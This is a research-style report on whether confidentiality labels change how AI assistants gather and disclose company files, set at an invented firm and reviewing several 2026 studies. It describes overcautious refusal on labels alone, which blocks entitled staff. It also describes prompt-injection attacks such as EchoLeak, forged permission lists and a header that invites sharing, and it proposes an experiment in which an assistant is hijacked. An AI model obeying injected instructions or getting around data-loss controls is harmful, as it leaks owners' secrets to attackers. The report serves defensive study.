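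With those markings in place, a simple classifier that weighs the words in each cable was right 99.0% of the time. Its accuracy was only 86.26% on a cleaned set of 16,000 cables, so the markings evidently contained information that the classifier could not get from the other words.

Most of the accuracy still came from the other words. About 52% of the cleaned cables were sensitive, so calling every cable sensitive would have been right only about half the time. Better software also recovered some of the lost accuracy. BERT, a small language model by current standards, reached 89.14% on the cleaned cables, and the researchers' own system reached 90.72%. Today's much larger models might narrow the gap further, but some of it may be impossible to close if officials relied on facts they left out of the cable.

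The study is only indirect evidence about theft. The classifier was trying to predict the officials' decision, and the markings repeat that decision, so it is unsurprising that they helped. A thief wants valuable files, and an official's "Secret" marking is an imperfect guide to value. The comparison is also a little rough, because the 99.0% comes from the raw collection and the 86.26% from a selected and cleaned set, which may differ in more than their markings. But if an attacker wants roughly what the organisation wants to protect, the result supports the invented example's assumption that an attacker can learn something from a label that a content search would miss.

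## Do models handle labelled material more carefully?

Models often take more care with a fact when told plainly that it is confidential, at least when nobody is attacking them. Vague warnings help much less, and it is unknown whether a bare label such as "Highly Confidential" restrains a hijacked assistant.

The label on Offer terms.docx lets the stranger's instruction single out that file, but the label might also make the model less likely to open the file or email its contents. If that effect were strong enough, Tarnbeck would lose less with the label than without it.

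Three studies from 2026 measured how models treat labelled material during ordinary work. None included an attacker, so they don't test what happens when one searches by label. Their results bear only indirectly on what happened to Joan.

### Opening a file and passing it on

An assistant can mishandle a file by reading its data into context (acquisition) or by revealing or sending that data (disclosure). Suppose Joan asks her assistant who serves lunch on Friday, and it opens Salary review.xlsx as well as the canteen rota. It has acquired pay data it did not need, even if its answer mentions only lunch. If it later quotes somebody's salary in an email, it has also disclosed the data.

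A warning in a file's name or in a search result could stop the model from reading the secret, because the model sees the warning before it opens the file. The model reads a header on the page together with the secret, so the header can only stop it from disclosing the secret.

Collecting information a task doesn't require may do no harm by itself, but it gives an attacker more to steal. The EchoLeak attack, for example, stole data already in Copilot's context. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI safety institutes, found both failures in simulations of everyday work, often in runs where the agent completed its task.

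### Warnings on files the task does not need

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 ordinary tasks, such as looking up one of a patient's test results. Each agent had eight tools for finding, reading and sending invented records, and could take up to six steps. The researchers decided beforehand how much information each task required, then recorded an acquisition whenever the tools' output included a sensitive item the task did not need.

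After each task, the researchers switched off the tools and asked the agent directly about the secret. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answer gave the secret away. The probe leakage rate is the share of cases in which it did. It measures what an agent reveals when asked directly, which is a harsher test than most real conversations.

The ten agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. The share of cases in which they acquired sensitive data they didn't need ranged from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks tended to acquire more of this data.

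In 163 of the cases, the agent could see a warning before it opened a file, because the file's name and properties carried a notice such as "CONFIDENTIAL: DO NOT READ". The text inside repeated the notice. These cases come closest to testing whether a label deters an agent from opening a file, but the results tables combine them with the other 1,019 cases and give no separate rate.

In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to check whether a clinical trial was complying with its rules. The agent made nine tool calls and opened a confidential assessment, which revealed that somebody had talked a participant out of leaving the trial. The agent left this out of its report but confirmed it when the researchers asked. The warning failed in that case, but the researchers picked the case as an illustration, so it does not show how often warnings fail.

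A separate rate for the 163 cases also would not show whether the warnings made agents more careful. If agents opened 30% of the marked files, the warnings might have had no effect, or they might have halved a rate of 60%. To find out, someone would have to run the same cases without the warnings.

### Forty-four cases with a warning in the text

In a different count, 44 cases have a marker in the sensitive text itself, consisting of a banner naming who may see the information, followed by a prohibition on sharing it. Zhang and colleagues compared probe leakage in these cases with leakage in the remaining 1,138.

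| Agent | Marked cases that leaked, of 44 | Marked cases | Other cases | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13 | 29.5% | 19.0% | +10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 61.4% | 51.5% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18 | 40.9% | 33.7% | +7.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15 | 34.1% | 29.4% | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27 | 61.4% | 57.4% | +4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 38.6% | 37.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 47.7% | 46.6% | +1.2 |
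| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 22.7% | 28.7% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 18.2% | 25.7% | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 9.1% | 17.0% | −7.9 |

Leakage was at least 3 points higher in the marked cases for five agents and at least 3 points lower for three. Zhang and colleagues go well beyond the evidence when they conclude that the marker backfires on five of the ten agents and that for most agents it works as a cue to engage with the content.

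The first problem is the small number of cases. With 44 cases, each one changes a rate by 2.3 points. The standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so at a rate of one half it is √(0.25/44), or about 7.5 points. Chance alone will often produce an error of that size, and about one time in twenty an error of 15 points or more. None of the ten differences in the table is as large as twice its own standard error. The average difference across the ten agents is 1.7 points, less than the change from a single case.

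The comparison is also unpaired, because the 44 marked cases involve different people, files and tasks from the other 1,138. They may have been easier to leak regardless of their markings. Testing ten agents does not rule this out, because all ten received the same 44 cases.

The acquisition rates give some reason to suspect such a difference. Qwen3-30B acquired unneeded data in 34.1% of the marked cases and 20.6% of the others. A marker inside a text can hardly have led the agent to acquire that text, because the agent had not yet read it. Unless some of these files also carried a warning visible before the file was opened, the gap must come from chance or from other features of the cases.

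According to an appendix to *PrivacyPeek*, the figures for the marked cases should be read only as a sign of the effect's direction and rough size. Even the direction is doubtful, because the data are also compatible with a marker that does nothing and, for most of the agents, with one that helps a little.

GPT-5.1 acquired data at almost the same rate in marked and other cases, about 20.5%, but leaked less in the marked ones. Its reasoning mentioned the marker, although it acquired the content anyway. This pattern would make sense if labels affected what the model leaked but not what it acquired. However, the fall in leakage is based on three or four cases.

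### An instruction to protect privacy

*PrivacyPeek* offers better evidence about instructions, because Zhang and colleagues ran three models on the same cases with and without an instruction that listed kinds of sensitive data and told the agent when to refuse. With the instruction, acquisition fell from 10.6% to 6.9% of cases for Qwen3-4B, from 16.0% to 10.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 29.4% to 16.8% for Llama 3.3 70B.

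More than half of the needless acquisition therefore remained in each model. Less explicit versions of the instruction lowered Llama 3.3 70B's rate less, to 22.9% and 20.6%. Zhang and colleagues consider their full instruction close to the best that prompting can do, since few organisations would write one so carefully. They did not test it on any commercial model, including the two Claude models, which had the highest acquisition rates of the ten.

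### What happens when somebody removes the warning

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports the matched comparison that *PrivacyPeek* lacks. It covers handoffs, in which one agent summarises a conversation and a second agent works from the summary. In one example, a scheduler needs to know that a person is busy but should not learn that the person is seeing an immigration lawyer.

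The researchers gave the second agent four kinds of request in each of twelve such scenarios, for a total of 48 outputs per condition. One request was neutral, and the others asked for a reason, an audit record or a short report. The facts in the handoff stayed the same across conditions, and only the warning changed.

With an explicit warning, GPT-5-mini leaked the private fact in 2 of 48 outputs, compared with 48 of 48 without it. DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open model, leaked the fact in 1 of 48 outputs with the warning and 37 of 48 without it. The content was identical and chance cannot plausibly explain gaps that large, so the warning must have made the difference. Neither model leaked the fact when the handoff left it out.

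In a further experiment, the researchers varied the wording of the warning. The first figure in each cell below counts outputs that contained a forbidden phrase or a known variant. The figure in brackets comes from an AI judge that also counted paraphrases and hints at the kind of secret involved.

| Warning in the handoff | GPT-5-mini, of 48 | DeepSeek-R1-32B, of 48 | Qwen3-32B, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
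| None | 44 (48) | 38 (47) | 35 (48) |
| "Use discretion" | 35 (44) | 24 (36) | 18 (31) |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 (10) | 5 (6) | 2 (1) |
| A statement that the fact is confidential | 2 (8) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| An order not to disclose the fact | 2 (2) | 2 (1) | 1 (2) |

Most of the improvement comes in the step from "use discretion" to "please consider not disclosing". The second wording is still mild, but it names the action to avoid. With "use discretion", the model has to work out both what is private and what to do about it.

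An ordinary label is hard to place in this table. "Highly Confidential" resembles the statement in the fourth row, but that statement concerns only one fact. The header on Offer terms.docx covers everything on the page, from the highest price to the company's address, and does not specify who may know what. A label such as "Internal" may give a model little more guidance than "use discretion". Tarnbeck might do better to put a plain rule in the label's explanatory note, which Microsoft's retrieval service can pass to the model. Wang and colleagues did not test labels of this kind.

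Explicit wording from whoever sets up the agent also helps. *Trilemma* (2026) compares three versions of one confidentiality sentence in the agents' standing instructions, across seven models. With no such sentence, 99 of 140 agents disclosed a private preference. A moderate sentence reduced that to 41, and a strict one to 2.

The pattern was different for a second private matter, somebody's lack of preparation for a piece of work. The number of agents that disclosed it fell from 35 to 17, then rose to 23 under the strictest wording. A few of those agents had a reason to disclose it, because the admission helped them argue for the assignment they wanted.

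### When one agent reads everything

Joan's assistant usually reads her files without a second agent, and warnings may be less effective in that setup. Wang and colleagues gave the original conversation, with its full warnings, to a single agent. GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 11. Without the warnings, they leaked in 43 and 36. The warnings prevented many leaks, but far fewer than in the handoff experiment.

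Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the handoff stating the warning as a rule the next agent could act on. A remark in the middle of a conversation is easier to miss or misread. A stronger model may need less help. One leading model, which the researchers do not name in their main results, leaked in only 1 of 48 outputs when it read the raw conversation.

### Warnings that disappear from summaries

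A warning can work only if it reaches the model that writes the response. Wang and colleagues measured how well summaries preserve warnings. An AI judge scored each warning 1 if it was intact, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if missing.

| Model | Warnings, ordinary handoffs | Warnings, 25-word summaries | Facts needed for the task, 25-word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
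| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

In the 25-word summaries, between 25% and 39% of the warnings disappeared completely, while none of the facts needed for the task did. The leading model did no better, scoring 0.53 for warnings. The researchers also tested 493 records of agents' work from another group's dataset, where warnings scored only 0.28 in short free-text summaries.

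Wang and colleagues tested whether summarisers drop warnings because they look like background. They relabelled the same warnings as instructions, and the scores barely changed.

The last column covers only harmless facts that the next agent needs, so these scores do not by themselves show that summaries keep secrets while dropping their warnings. A very short summary may drop both. When the researchers passed information through three agents in a row, later summaries sometimes dropped the secret along with its warning, and leaks became rarer.

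Still, models seldom add a warning of their own. One of the researchers read 40 handoffs written from prompts that gave no hint of privacy. Nearly all of them passed on the protected fact, and only three added any restriction on it. At Tarnbeck, Joan's unlabelled notes of the bank call would start out without a warning. A summary of Offer terms.docx could also end up without one if it lost the file's header, which label inheritance is meant to prevent.

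### Lists of who may know

Wang and colleagues also replaced the prose warning with a list of permitted audiences for each fact. They wrote the lists themselves from the correct answers and told the second agent to mention a fact only to an audience on that fact's list. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked in none of 48 outputs, and Qwen3-32B leaked in 4.

The researchers then corrupted the lists. When they reversed the meaning, so that the list appeared to permit what it should have forbidden, the three models leaked in 44, 38 and 35 of 48 outputs, about as many as with no warning. Just misspelling a field name brought back between 14 and 23 leaks. When the share of wrong audience entries rose from 5% to 30%, leaks rose from 2 to 11 for GPT-5-mini and from 3 to 15 for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

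The models evidently relied on the list and did little to check it against the content. That helps when the list is right, but it also means an attacker can use forged labels. The list worked no better than an explicit written warning, which held leaks to 0, 1 and 1 of 48 in the same set of tests.

Correct lists of permitted readers may be hard to obtain. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) had six models label invented clinical documents. The models assigned the right sensitivity level to 78–86% of the documents, but in the worst configuration they reproduced the list of permitted readers for only 23%. If the same holds at Tarnbeck, a model could probably label Offer terms.docx as highly confidential, but it would be less likely to list the outside lawyer as a permitted reader and leave out the sales director.

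### A header that says "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE"

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tested short headers that look much more like office labels. The study used ten invented records, each with a name, email address, phone number, account number, internal note and access credential. Each record had three versions, one headed "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY", one with no header, and one headed "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE". The study ran every version four times on each of four models, for a total of 480 trials.

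The model had already received the record, so the study did not test how models acquire information. The model decided only whether to message an outside agent and, if so, what to write. Mahapatra counted a trial as a disclosure if the message contained an exact copy of any of the six values.

| Model | Confidential header | No header | Public header |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
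| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

The confidential header had almost no room to reduce disclosures. The three GPT models disclosed nothing from records without a header, so adding one could not lower their rate. Claude Sonnet 5 made 5 disclosures without the header and 1 with it, but seven of the ten records showed no change. Mahapatra rightly treats the header's effect as unmeasured. One likely reason for the low rates is that every model had standing instructions not to send confidential, internal or sensitive content without authorisation, which may already have prevented disclosures that the header would otherwise have prevented.

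Claude Sonnet 5 sent 5 messages about records with no header and 37 about records with the public header, and every message disclosed at least one exact value. Disclosures increased for all ten records, mainly because the public header made Claude more likely to send a message at all. GPT-5.6 Luna sent a message in at least 36 of 40 trials whatever the header, but it copied values from the record only when the header was public.

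Claude Sonnet 5 treated the header as permission to send the record, which is reasonable if the record's owner really did mark it as public. Claude did not follow the header blindly, since it never copied the access credential in any of the 40 public trials. The header also combined "PUBLIC" with "OK TO SHARE", which explicitly grants permission, so the study does not show whether "PUBLIC" alone would have had the same effect.

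Comparing only confidential and public headers can make the confidential label seem more protective than it is. An earlier version of the experiment had only those two headers, and Claude's disclosure rate was 90 percentage points lower with the confidential one. When Mahapatra added records with no header, the gap was the same, but most of it came from the public header. Of the 36 extra disclosures with the public header, 32 were an increase over having no header, so the confidential header accounted for only 4.

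Models can take the word "confidential" as permission to disclose when it describes a place rather than a document. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) reports that a written claim that the setting was confidential raised models' average score for disclosing intellectual property from 0.303 to 0.445. When the models instead received a signal that a security check had failed, the score dropped to 0.091. At Tarnbeck, a model might take a Teams channel called "Confidential" as a safe place to discuss the highest price, even if some of the channel's members should not know it.

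### Why the results differ

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things.

| | Nobody attacking | An attacker directing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | *PrivacyPeek* has 163 cases with a visible warning, but no matching cases without one | Nobody appears to have measured the effect of a label |
| Disclosure | Explicit warnings prevented most leaks in *Facts Without Rules*. Mahapatra's models leaked too rarely to show whether a confidential header helps. The 44 marked cases in *PrivacyPeek* are too few to tell | Nobody appears to have measured the effect of a label |

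The most reliable finding is that, when nobody is attacking, an explicit warning about a particular fact can make a large difference to whether a model discloses it. The 44 cases in *PrivacyPeek* do not contradict this, since they could not have detected a modest effect in either direction. The two studies also used different tasks. Wang and colleagues asked the model to write something for an audience, which it could do well without the secret, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked for the secret itself, so a model could protect it only by refusing to answer.

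The evidence has a larger gap on how models acquire labelled material, which matters more for theft. A hijacked assistant that searches for labelled files sees the label before it opens any of them, as the agents did in the 163 cases.

Results from ordinary work may not carry over to an attack. When Joan asks for a summary to send to the sales team, leaving out the highest price follows the label and is also what she wants. An injected instruction makes the label conflict with what the model believes Joan wants. The attacker can also claim that Joan has approved the transfer. Claude Sonnet 5's response to the public header suggests that apparent permission can matter a great deal.

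Some evidence suggests that models stay careful with certain secrets even under attack. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes injected instructions in simulated banking tasks, with no confidentiality labels. Requests for personal data other than the password succeeded most often, up to 93% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Requests for the password alone succeeded less often, and some models refused them outright. The success rate rose considerably when the attacker asked for the password together with one or two other details. The models are old, and they had presumably learned from training that passwords are secret. A label would have to make a model protect something that looks ordinary, such as next year's price list.

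### An experiment with a hijacked assistant

Researchers could test the effect of labels directly by hijacking an assistant in an isolated simulation of an invented firm and varying only the labels. The firm would need a few thousand files, and the researchers would decide in advance which ones an attacker would value. Comparing labelled with unlabelled files would show whether labels change the outcome, but four conditions would be needed to separate the reasons why.

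| Labels on the files | What the injected instruction asks for | What the condition reveals |
|---|---|---|
| None | Valuable files on a subject | How much the attacker gets without labels |
| Accurate | Valuable files on a subject | Whether labels restrain the model, or guide it unprompted |
| The same number, placed at random | Valuable files on a subject | The effect of the warning when it carries no information about value |
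| Accurate | Labelled files on that subject | What an attacker gains by using the labels deliberately |

The random labels are important because an accurate label both warns the model and identifies a valuable file, and these effects could cancel out. A random label gives the same warning without showing which files are valuable. Ordinary requests from an honest user should run alongside the attacks, to show whether the labels also stop the assistant from doing its job.

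For each run, the researchers would record which files the search returned, which the assistant opened and which left the firm. That would show whether a label affects what the assistant obtains or what it discloses. They should also try the label in different places, such as the file name, the search results and the page header, and compare a bare "Highly Confidential" with an explicit rule against sending the file outside the firm.

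Mahapatra's study shows the need for a trial run first. Labels cannot noticeably lower an attack's success rate if it is already near zero, or raise it if it is already 100%, so an attack that works on unlabelled files about half the time leaves room for a change in either direction. An 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% would take roughly 390 independent runs per condition, nearly nine times the number of marked cases in *PrivacyPeek*. Testing matched versions of the same scenario could reduce that number, but repeating one scenario many times would not, because the repeats are not independent.

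At the invented firm with 50,000 files, an attacker who took 20 files got 6 valuable ones by searching file contents, 8 by choosing on labels and about 19 by combining the two. The model's caution would have to stop a quarter of the thefts that would otherwise have succeeded to cancel the gain from labels alone, and about two-thirds to cancel the gain from combining labels with a content search.

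## How should a model respond when asked to gather or send labelled material?

A model should treat a label as a reason to check who asked for the material and where it is going, and should rarely refuse because of the label alone. Joan, the assistant's user, might ask for a summary of a labelled file, Offer terms.docx, and a stranger might ask for the same file by email. A rule based only on the label would treat both requests the same way.

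### Five parts of an information flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. Her paper *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* defines the transmission principle as the condition that governs how the flow occurs.

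In slides for a talk, Nissenbaum (2013) lists some of these conditions, including consent, sale, theft, a warrant and "confidentially". A "Confidential" label therefore supplies roughly one of the five parameters. It restricts how the material may move, but usually leaves open who may receive it and for what purpose.

The other parameters can determine whether sharing is acceptable. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, part of a textbook on social research, notes that many patients would not mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The records are equally sensitive in both cases. Norms can also require disclosure. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, quotes Nissenbaum's description of information that is "allowable, expected, or even demanded to be revealed" in a given setting. For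 example, Tarnbeck's lawyer has to see an offer to advise on it.

The table applies the five parameters to two journeys that Offer terms.docx might make.

| Parameter | Joan sends the file to the firm's lawyer | The stranger's email succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Tarnbeck and the competitor | Tarnbeck and the competitor |
| Type of information | The terms of a planned purchase | The terms of a planned purchase |
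| Sender | Joan, through her assistant | Joan's assistant, without her knowledge |
| Recipient | A lawyer who works for Tarnbeck | An unknown outsider |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for legal advice | By stealth |

Nissenbaum's theory is about personal information, so it fits Salary review.xlsx better than a file about two companies. Applying it to trade secrets is a modest extension, because business confidentiality also depends on who receives the information and on what terms.

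An assistant has to decide whether to gather or send the material at all, so it also needs to know who asked for it and how much of it the task requires. If the stranger's email succeeds, the data leaves from Joan's account even though the stranger requested it. Someone who should receive one clause may not need the whole file. The label should therefore prompt the model to check who is asking, for what task, how much the task needs and who will receive the material.

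### The case for refusing on the label alone

One advantage of a flat refusal is that administrators can state the rule in a sentence and test it easily. Another is that attackers have fewer ways around it. A model that weighs purposes and roles may accept an invented purpose or a false claim of approval, but neither would work on a model that refuses every request involving material labelled "Highly Confidential". The attacker would have to hide the label or trick the model into treating it as changed.

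The rule harms the people the label was meant to serve. Suppose Tarnbeck's staff make 2,000 requests a month that involve Highly Confidential files, and an attacker makes one more. The rule would block the theft along with 2,000 ordinary requests. Staff who need the assistant's help would then have a reason to label their files General, which would weaken every other protection that depends on the label.

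The rule protects less than it seems to, because it doesn't cover Joan's unlabelled notes of the bank call. A refusal can also reveal that a labelled file exists. If Tarnbeck wants to keep a class of files away from its assistant, it can use software such as the DLP policy for Copilot, which works even when an attacker has fooled the model.

A less drastic approach is to give the model the organisation's rules about who may see what. Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) study this as "sensitivity awareness" in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, meaning that a model keeps to predefined access rights in company data. Such a model would give Joan the highest price and withhold it from the sales director. During a hijacking, it would also have to recognise that the data was going to the stranger, because Joan herself is allowed to see it.

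### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 27 October version ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then those from the user. Attachments and tool results have no authority by default, so a model must treat any instructions in them "as information rather than instructions to follow", but a user or developer can grant them some authority.

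The same version has rules for private and privileged data. Before each tool call that involves sensitive data, the model should assess four things:

- how sensitive the information is and how it is classified
- whether the recipient is trustworthy, and whether the tool's reply will contain sensitive information
- what side effects the tool has
- whether sharing the information fits the agreed scope of the task or the user's intent

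A confidentiality label helps with the first of these but helps little with the others. If the model is still unsure about the information or the tool, OpenAI wants it to ask the user for authorisation or avoid the call. OpenAI also wants the model to lean towards treating content as confidential when a message doesn't mark what is private and what is shareable.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec in December 2025, in August 2026 and on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement of the October update, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the document is now organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. It also reports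 that OpenAI now asks models to follow relevant social and professional norms. This requirement is close to contextual integrity, though OpenAI may not have had that theory in mind.

The 2025 rules on confidential data probably still describe what OpenAI wants, although the wording may have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the confidentiality rules in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates. However, the rules are statements of intent, and OpenAI admits in the new version that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

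Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that it is meant to teach Claude "how to think, not just what to do". This aim suggests that Claude should weigh a label together with the rest of a request, but that is an inference, not a rule about confidential files.

OpenAI's 2025 rules settle some of the requests that an assistant at Tarnbeck might receive and leave others to judgement.

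### A user wants a summary of a confidential file

Joan attaches Salary review.xlsx and asks for a one-page summary for her own use. The assistant should write it without asking her to confirm or lecturing her about how sensitive pay is.

In a very similar case from OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user attaches an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI classes a refusal as a violation. It tells models to assume that users have the right to provide the content they provide, and it reasons that a model adds very little risk by transforming material the user already has. OpenAI wrote this rule for content that the user supplies directly. The reasoning should also cover a file that Joan asks the assistant to find, since she can open it herself, but this is an inference.

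The complaint that refusals obstruct people who are entitled to the files is decisive here. Joan can already open the spreadsheet and read every salary, so a refusal wouldn't keep the salaries from her. It might even make a leak more likely, if she then pasted the figures into an AI service that Tarnbeck doesn't control.

The assistant should tell Joan whether the summary has inherited the spreadsheet's Confidential label. If it hasn't, she needs to know that the page contains pay data and that software may not recognise it as confidential.

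The assistant should respond differently if the audience or the request changes. If Joan asked in a Teams channel, everyone there would receive the reply, so the assistant should offer to answer her privately. If she wanted a summary to send to all staff, it should leave out individual salaries and show her the draft. If she had asked only who serves lunch on Friday, it should not have opened the spreadsheet.

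### A compliance officer wants a list of every Highly Confidential file

Martin Oakes, Tarnbeck's compliance officer, asks the assistant for a list of everything marked Highly Confidential so he can check whether staff are labelling files properly. A thief might make the same request, and Mandiant's detection rules treat a search for "confidential" as a possible sign of an intruder.

The assistant can't verify that Oakes is the person typing. An intruder with his password would have the same account and permissions, and probably a plausible story about an audit. Asking for the reason would achieve little, since a thief can lie. Barradell-Johns's testers, for instance, had more success with SharePoint agents when they posed as staff protecting the organisation. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules on illicit requests, a model should never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to comply.

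Because the assistant can't verify authority, there is good reason to check identity in the sign-in system and to limit what each account can open. This is a weaker reason to refuse Oakes, since an assistant that refused everyone whose identity it couldn't prove would also have to refuse Joan. The assistant can still limit the damage if the person turns out to be an intruder.

The assistant should therefore produce the list but keep it narrow. Oakes needs each file's title, owner, location and date of labelling. He doesn't need summaries, so the assistant should not open the files to write them. This follows the 2025 Model Spec's general advice to keep a task's breadth and access to a minimum. Titles can also reveal secrets, so the list should stay inside Tarnbeck and carry the label of the files it describes.

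It should also tell Oakes that the list includes only labelled files that his account can open. Joan's notes of the bank call won't appear because nobody labelled them, although a missing label is the sort of mistake a compliance officer wants to catch.

The assistant could offer to search for unlabelled files whose contents look sensitive. That would make the audit much better, but it would also give a thief a more useful list than the labels do. Tarnbeck could reasonably reserve that search for a separate audit tool that records its use, and the assistant could reasonably direct Oakes there.

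If Oakes asked the assistant to copy all the files into one folder, it should ask which ones the audit requires, because he would now be requesting the files themselves rather than a list of them. It should decline to send the list to a personal email address. If a sales representative asked for the same list, the assistant might reasonably offer a search limited to that person's own projects. An administrator could also use the assistant's standing instructions to specify which roles may request inventories.

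### An email contains an instruction to collect confidential files

Joan asks the assistant to summarise her morning's mail, and one message contains an instruction to gather Highly Confidential files about the purchase and send them to an outside address. The assistant should finish the summary without searching for the files or sending anything.

OpenAI's rule about tool results covers this case. Joan asked for a summary, and the email reached the assistant as something to summarise. The stranger has no authority over the assistant, however polite or urgent the email is.

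A model should decide whether to gather or send files based on where the instruction came from, and the label should play no part. Unlabelled files may be just as sensitive as labelled ones, so the label is a poor test for injected instructions. A model that refused a stranger's email only because it asked for Highly Confidential files would comply with one that asked for "the notes from the bank call", and the stranger would get the same information. The model should refuse an injected request even if it asks for something as harmless as the canteen rota.

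The assistant should tell Joan that the message contained an instruction to collect files on the purchase and send them out. It should also give her the sender's address and confirm that it didn't collect or send the files. She may want to warn whoever handles security, especially since the stranger seems to know about the purchase.

OpenAI's closest example from 2025 goes slightly further. A user pastes in an article about productivity, and the last line asks the model to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security numbers) and forward the results. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the model helps with the article, points out the odd request and asks whether the user meant it. Asking makes sense there because the line was part of the user's own message, so the user might have written it. Joan's email arrived through a tool, so that doubt doesn't arise. Offering to carry out the stranger's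 instruction would only create the risk that she agrees without reading it properly.

That example is also easy, because the destination address begins with the word "attacker". Mowshowitz criticises many examples in the 2026 version because their answers are overdetermined and give little guidance on difficult cases, and the same could be said of this one. The EchoLeak researchers wrote their email as if to a human colleague. A realistic message to Joan might ask her to have the latest terms ready for the lawyers and give an address to copy in. The model can't rely on such a message looking hostile, so it has to keep track of who wrote it. Models don't do that reliably, and publishing a rule doesn't make them reliable.

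The answer would change if Joan delegated some authority to the email. If the finance director wrote to ask for the offer terms and Joan told the assistant to do what the director wanted, the instruction would be hers. Even then, the assistant should check the recipient and how much material it would be sending. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company web page, but an attacker has altered the page to also tell readers to turn off two-factor authentication. The preferred response is to stop and ask, because the user's general approval of the page did not cover turning off that protection.

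According to OpenAI's notes on the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a programmer who asks for a new feature presumably wants the model to follow the project's instruction file. It is hard to see how a request to summarize the morning's mail could similarly imply permission to send files to strangers.

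### A user wants a contract sent to outside counsel

Joan asks the assistant to email the draft purchase contract, labelled Highly Confidential, to the firm's outside lawyer. The assistant should send it if she has clearly identified both the file and the lawyer. Getting legal advice is an ordinary reason to send a confidential contract outside a company, and the label's access rule already allows the lawyer to open it.

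The assistant should still attach only the current draft and keep the label and encryption in place. Most importantly, it should check where the lawyer's address came from. An address that Joan typed or that is in her contacts is much safer than one from an email that arrived this morning. An attacker who can't make the assistant send a contract might still be able to redirect one that a user has asked it to send.

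If the recipient's address is new or ambiguous, the assistant should ask the user before sending a labelled file, because the disclosure can't be undone once an outsider has read it. The question should show the full address, the file's name and label, and the reason for asking, such as that the user has never written to this address. If the assistant asks only whether to proceed, the user can't check what is being sent or to whom.

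The model should not ask for confirmation every time, because people who face frequent confirmations start to approve them unread. OpenAI warns in its 2025 Model Spec that confirming trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming everything. Suppose the assistant takes 40 actions a day on labelled files for Joan. Two of them send something outside the firm, and one in ten of those messages goes to an address she has never used.

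| When the assistant asks | Questions in a five-day week |
|---|---|
| Before every action on a labelled file | 200 |
| Before every message that takes one outside the firm | 10 |
| Only when the outside address is new | 1 |

Joan might well read one question a week. She will not read 200, and the one that matters would look like all the rest.

An assistant that asks for confirmation less often can miss attacks. The Copilot Cowork attack sent its messages to the user's own inbox, which isn't a new address, so the last rule in the table would not have caught it. The measured failures of user approval are another reason not to treat confirmation as the main defence. Confirmation is best kept for questions that Joan can answer and the assistant can't, such as whether the lawyer has changed firms.

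After sending the contract, the assistant should tell Joan which version it sent, to which address, and that the label stayed on. If data loss prevention (DLP) software blocks the email, the assistant should report the block and stop. Pasting the contract's text into a new message might get past the software, but Joan's request to send a file doesn't authorise the assistant to work around Tarnbeck's controls.

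A lawyer acting for the competitor is also "outside counsel", and sending the draft to that lawyer could reveal Tarnbeck's negotiating position. If Joan's request could mean either lawyer, the assistant should ask which one she means. If she wants advice on only one clause, it might suggest sending just that clause.

### A user wants the label removed before sending

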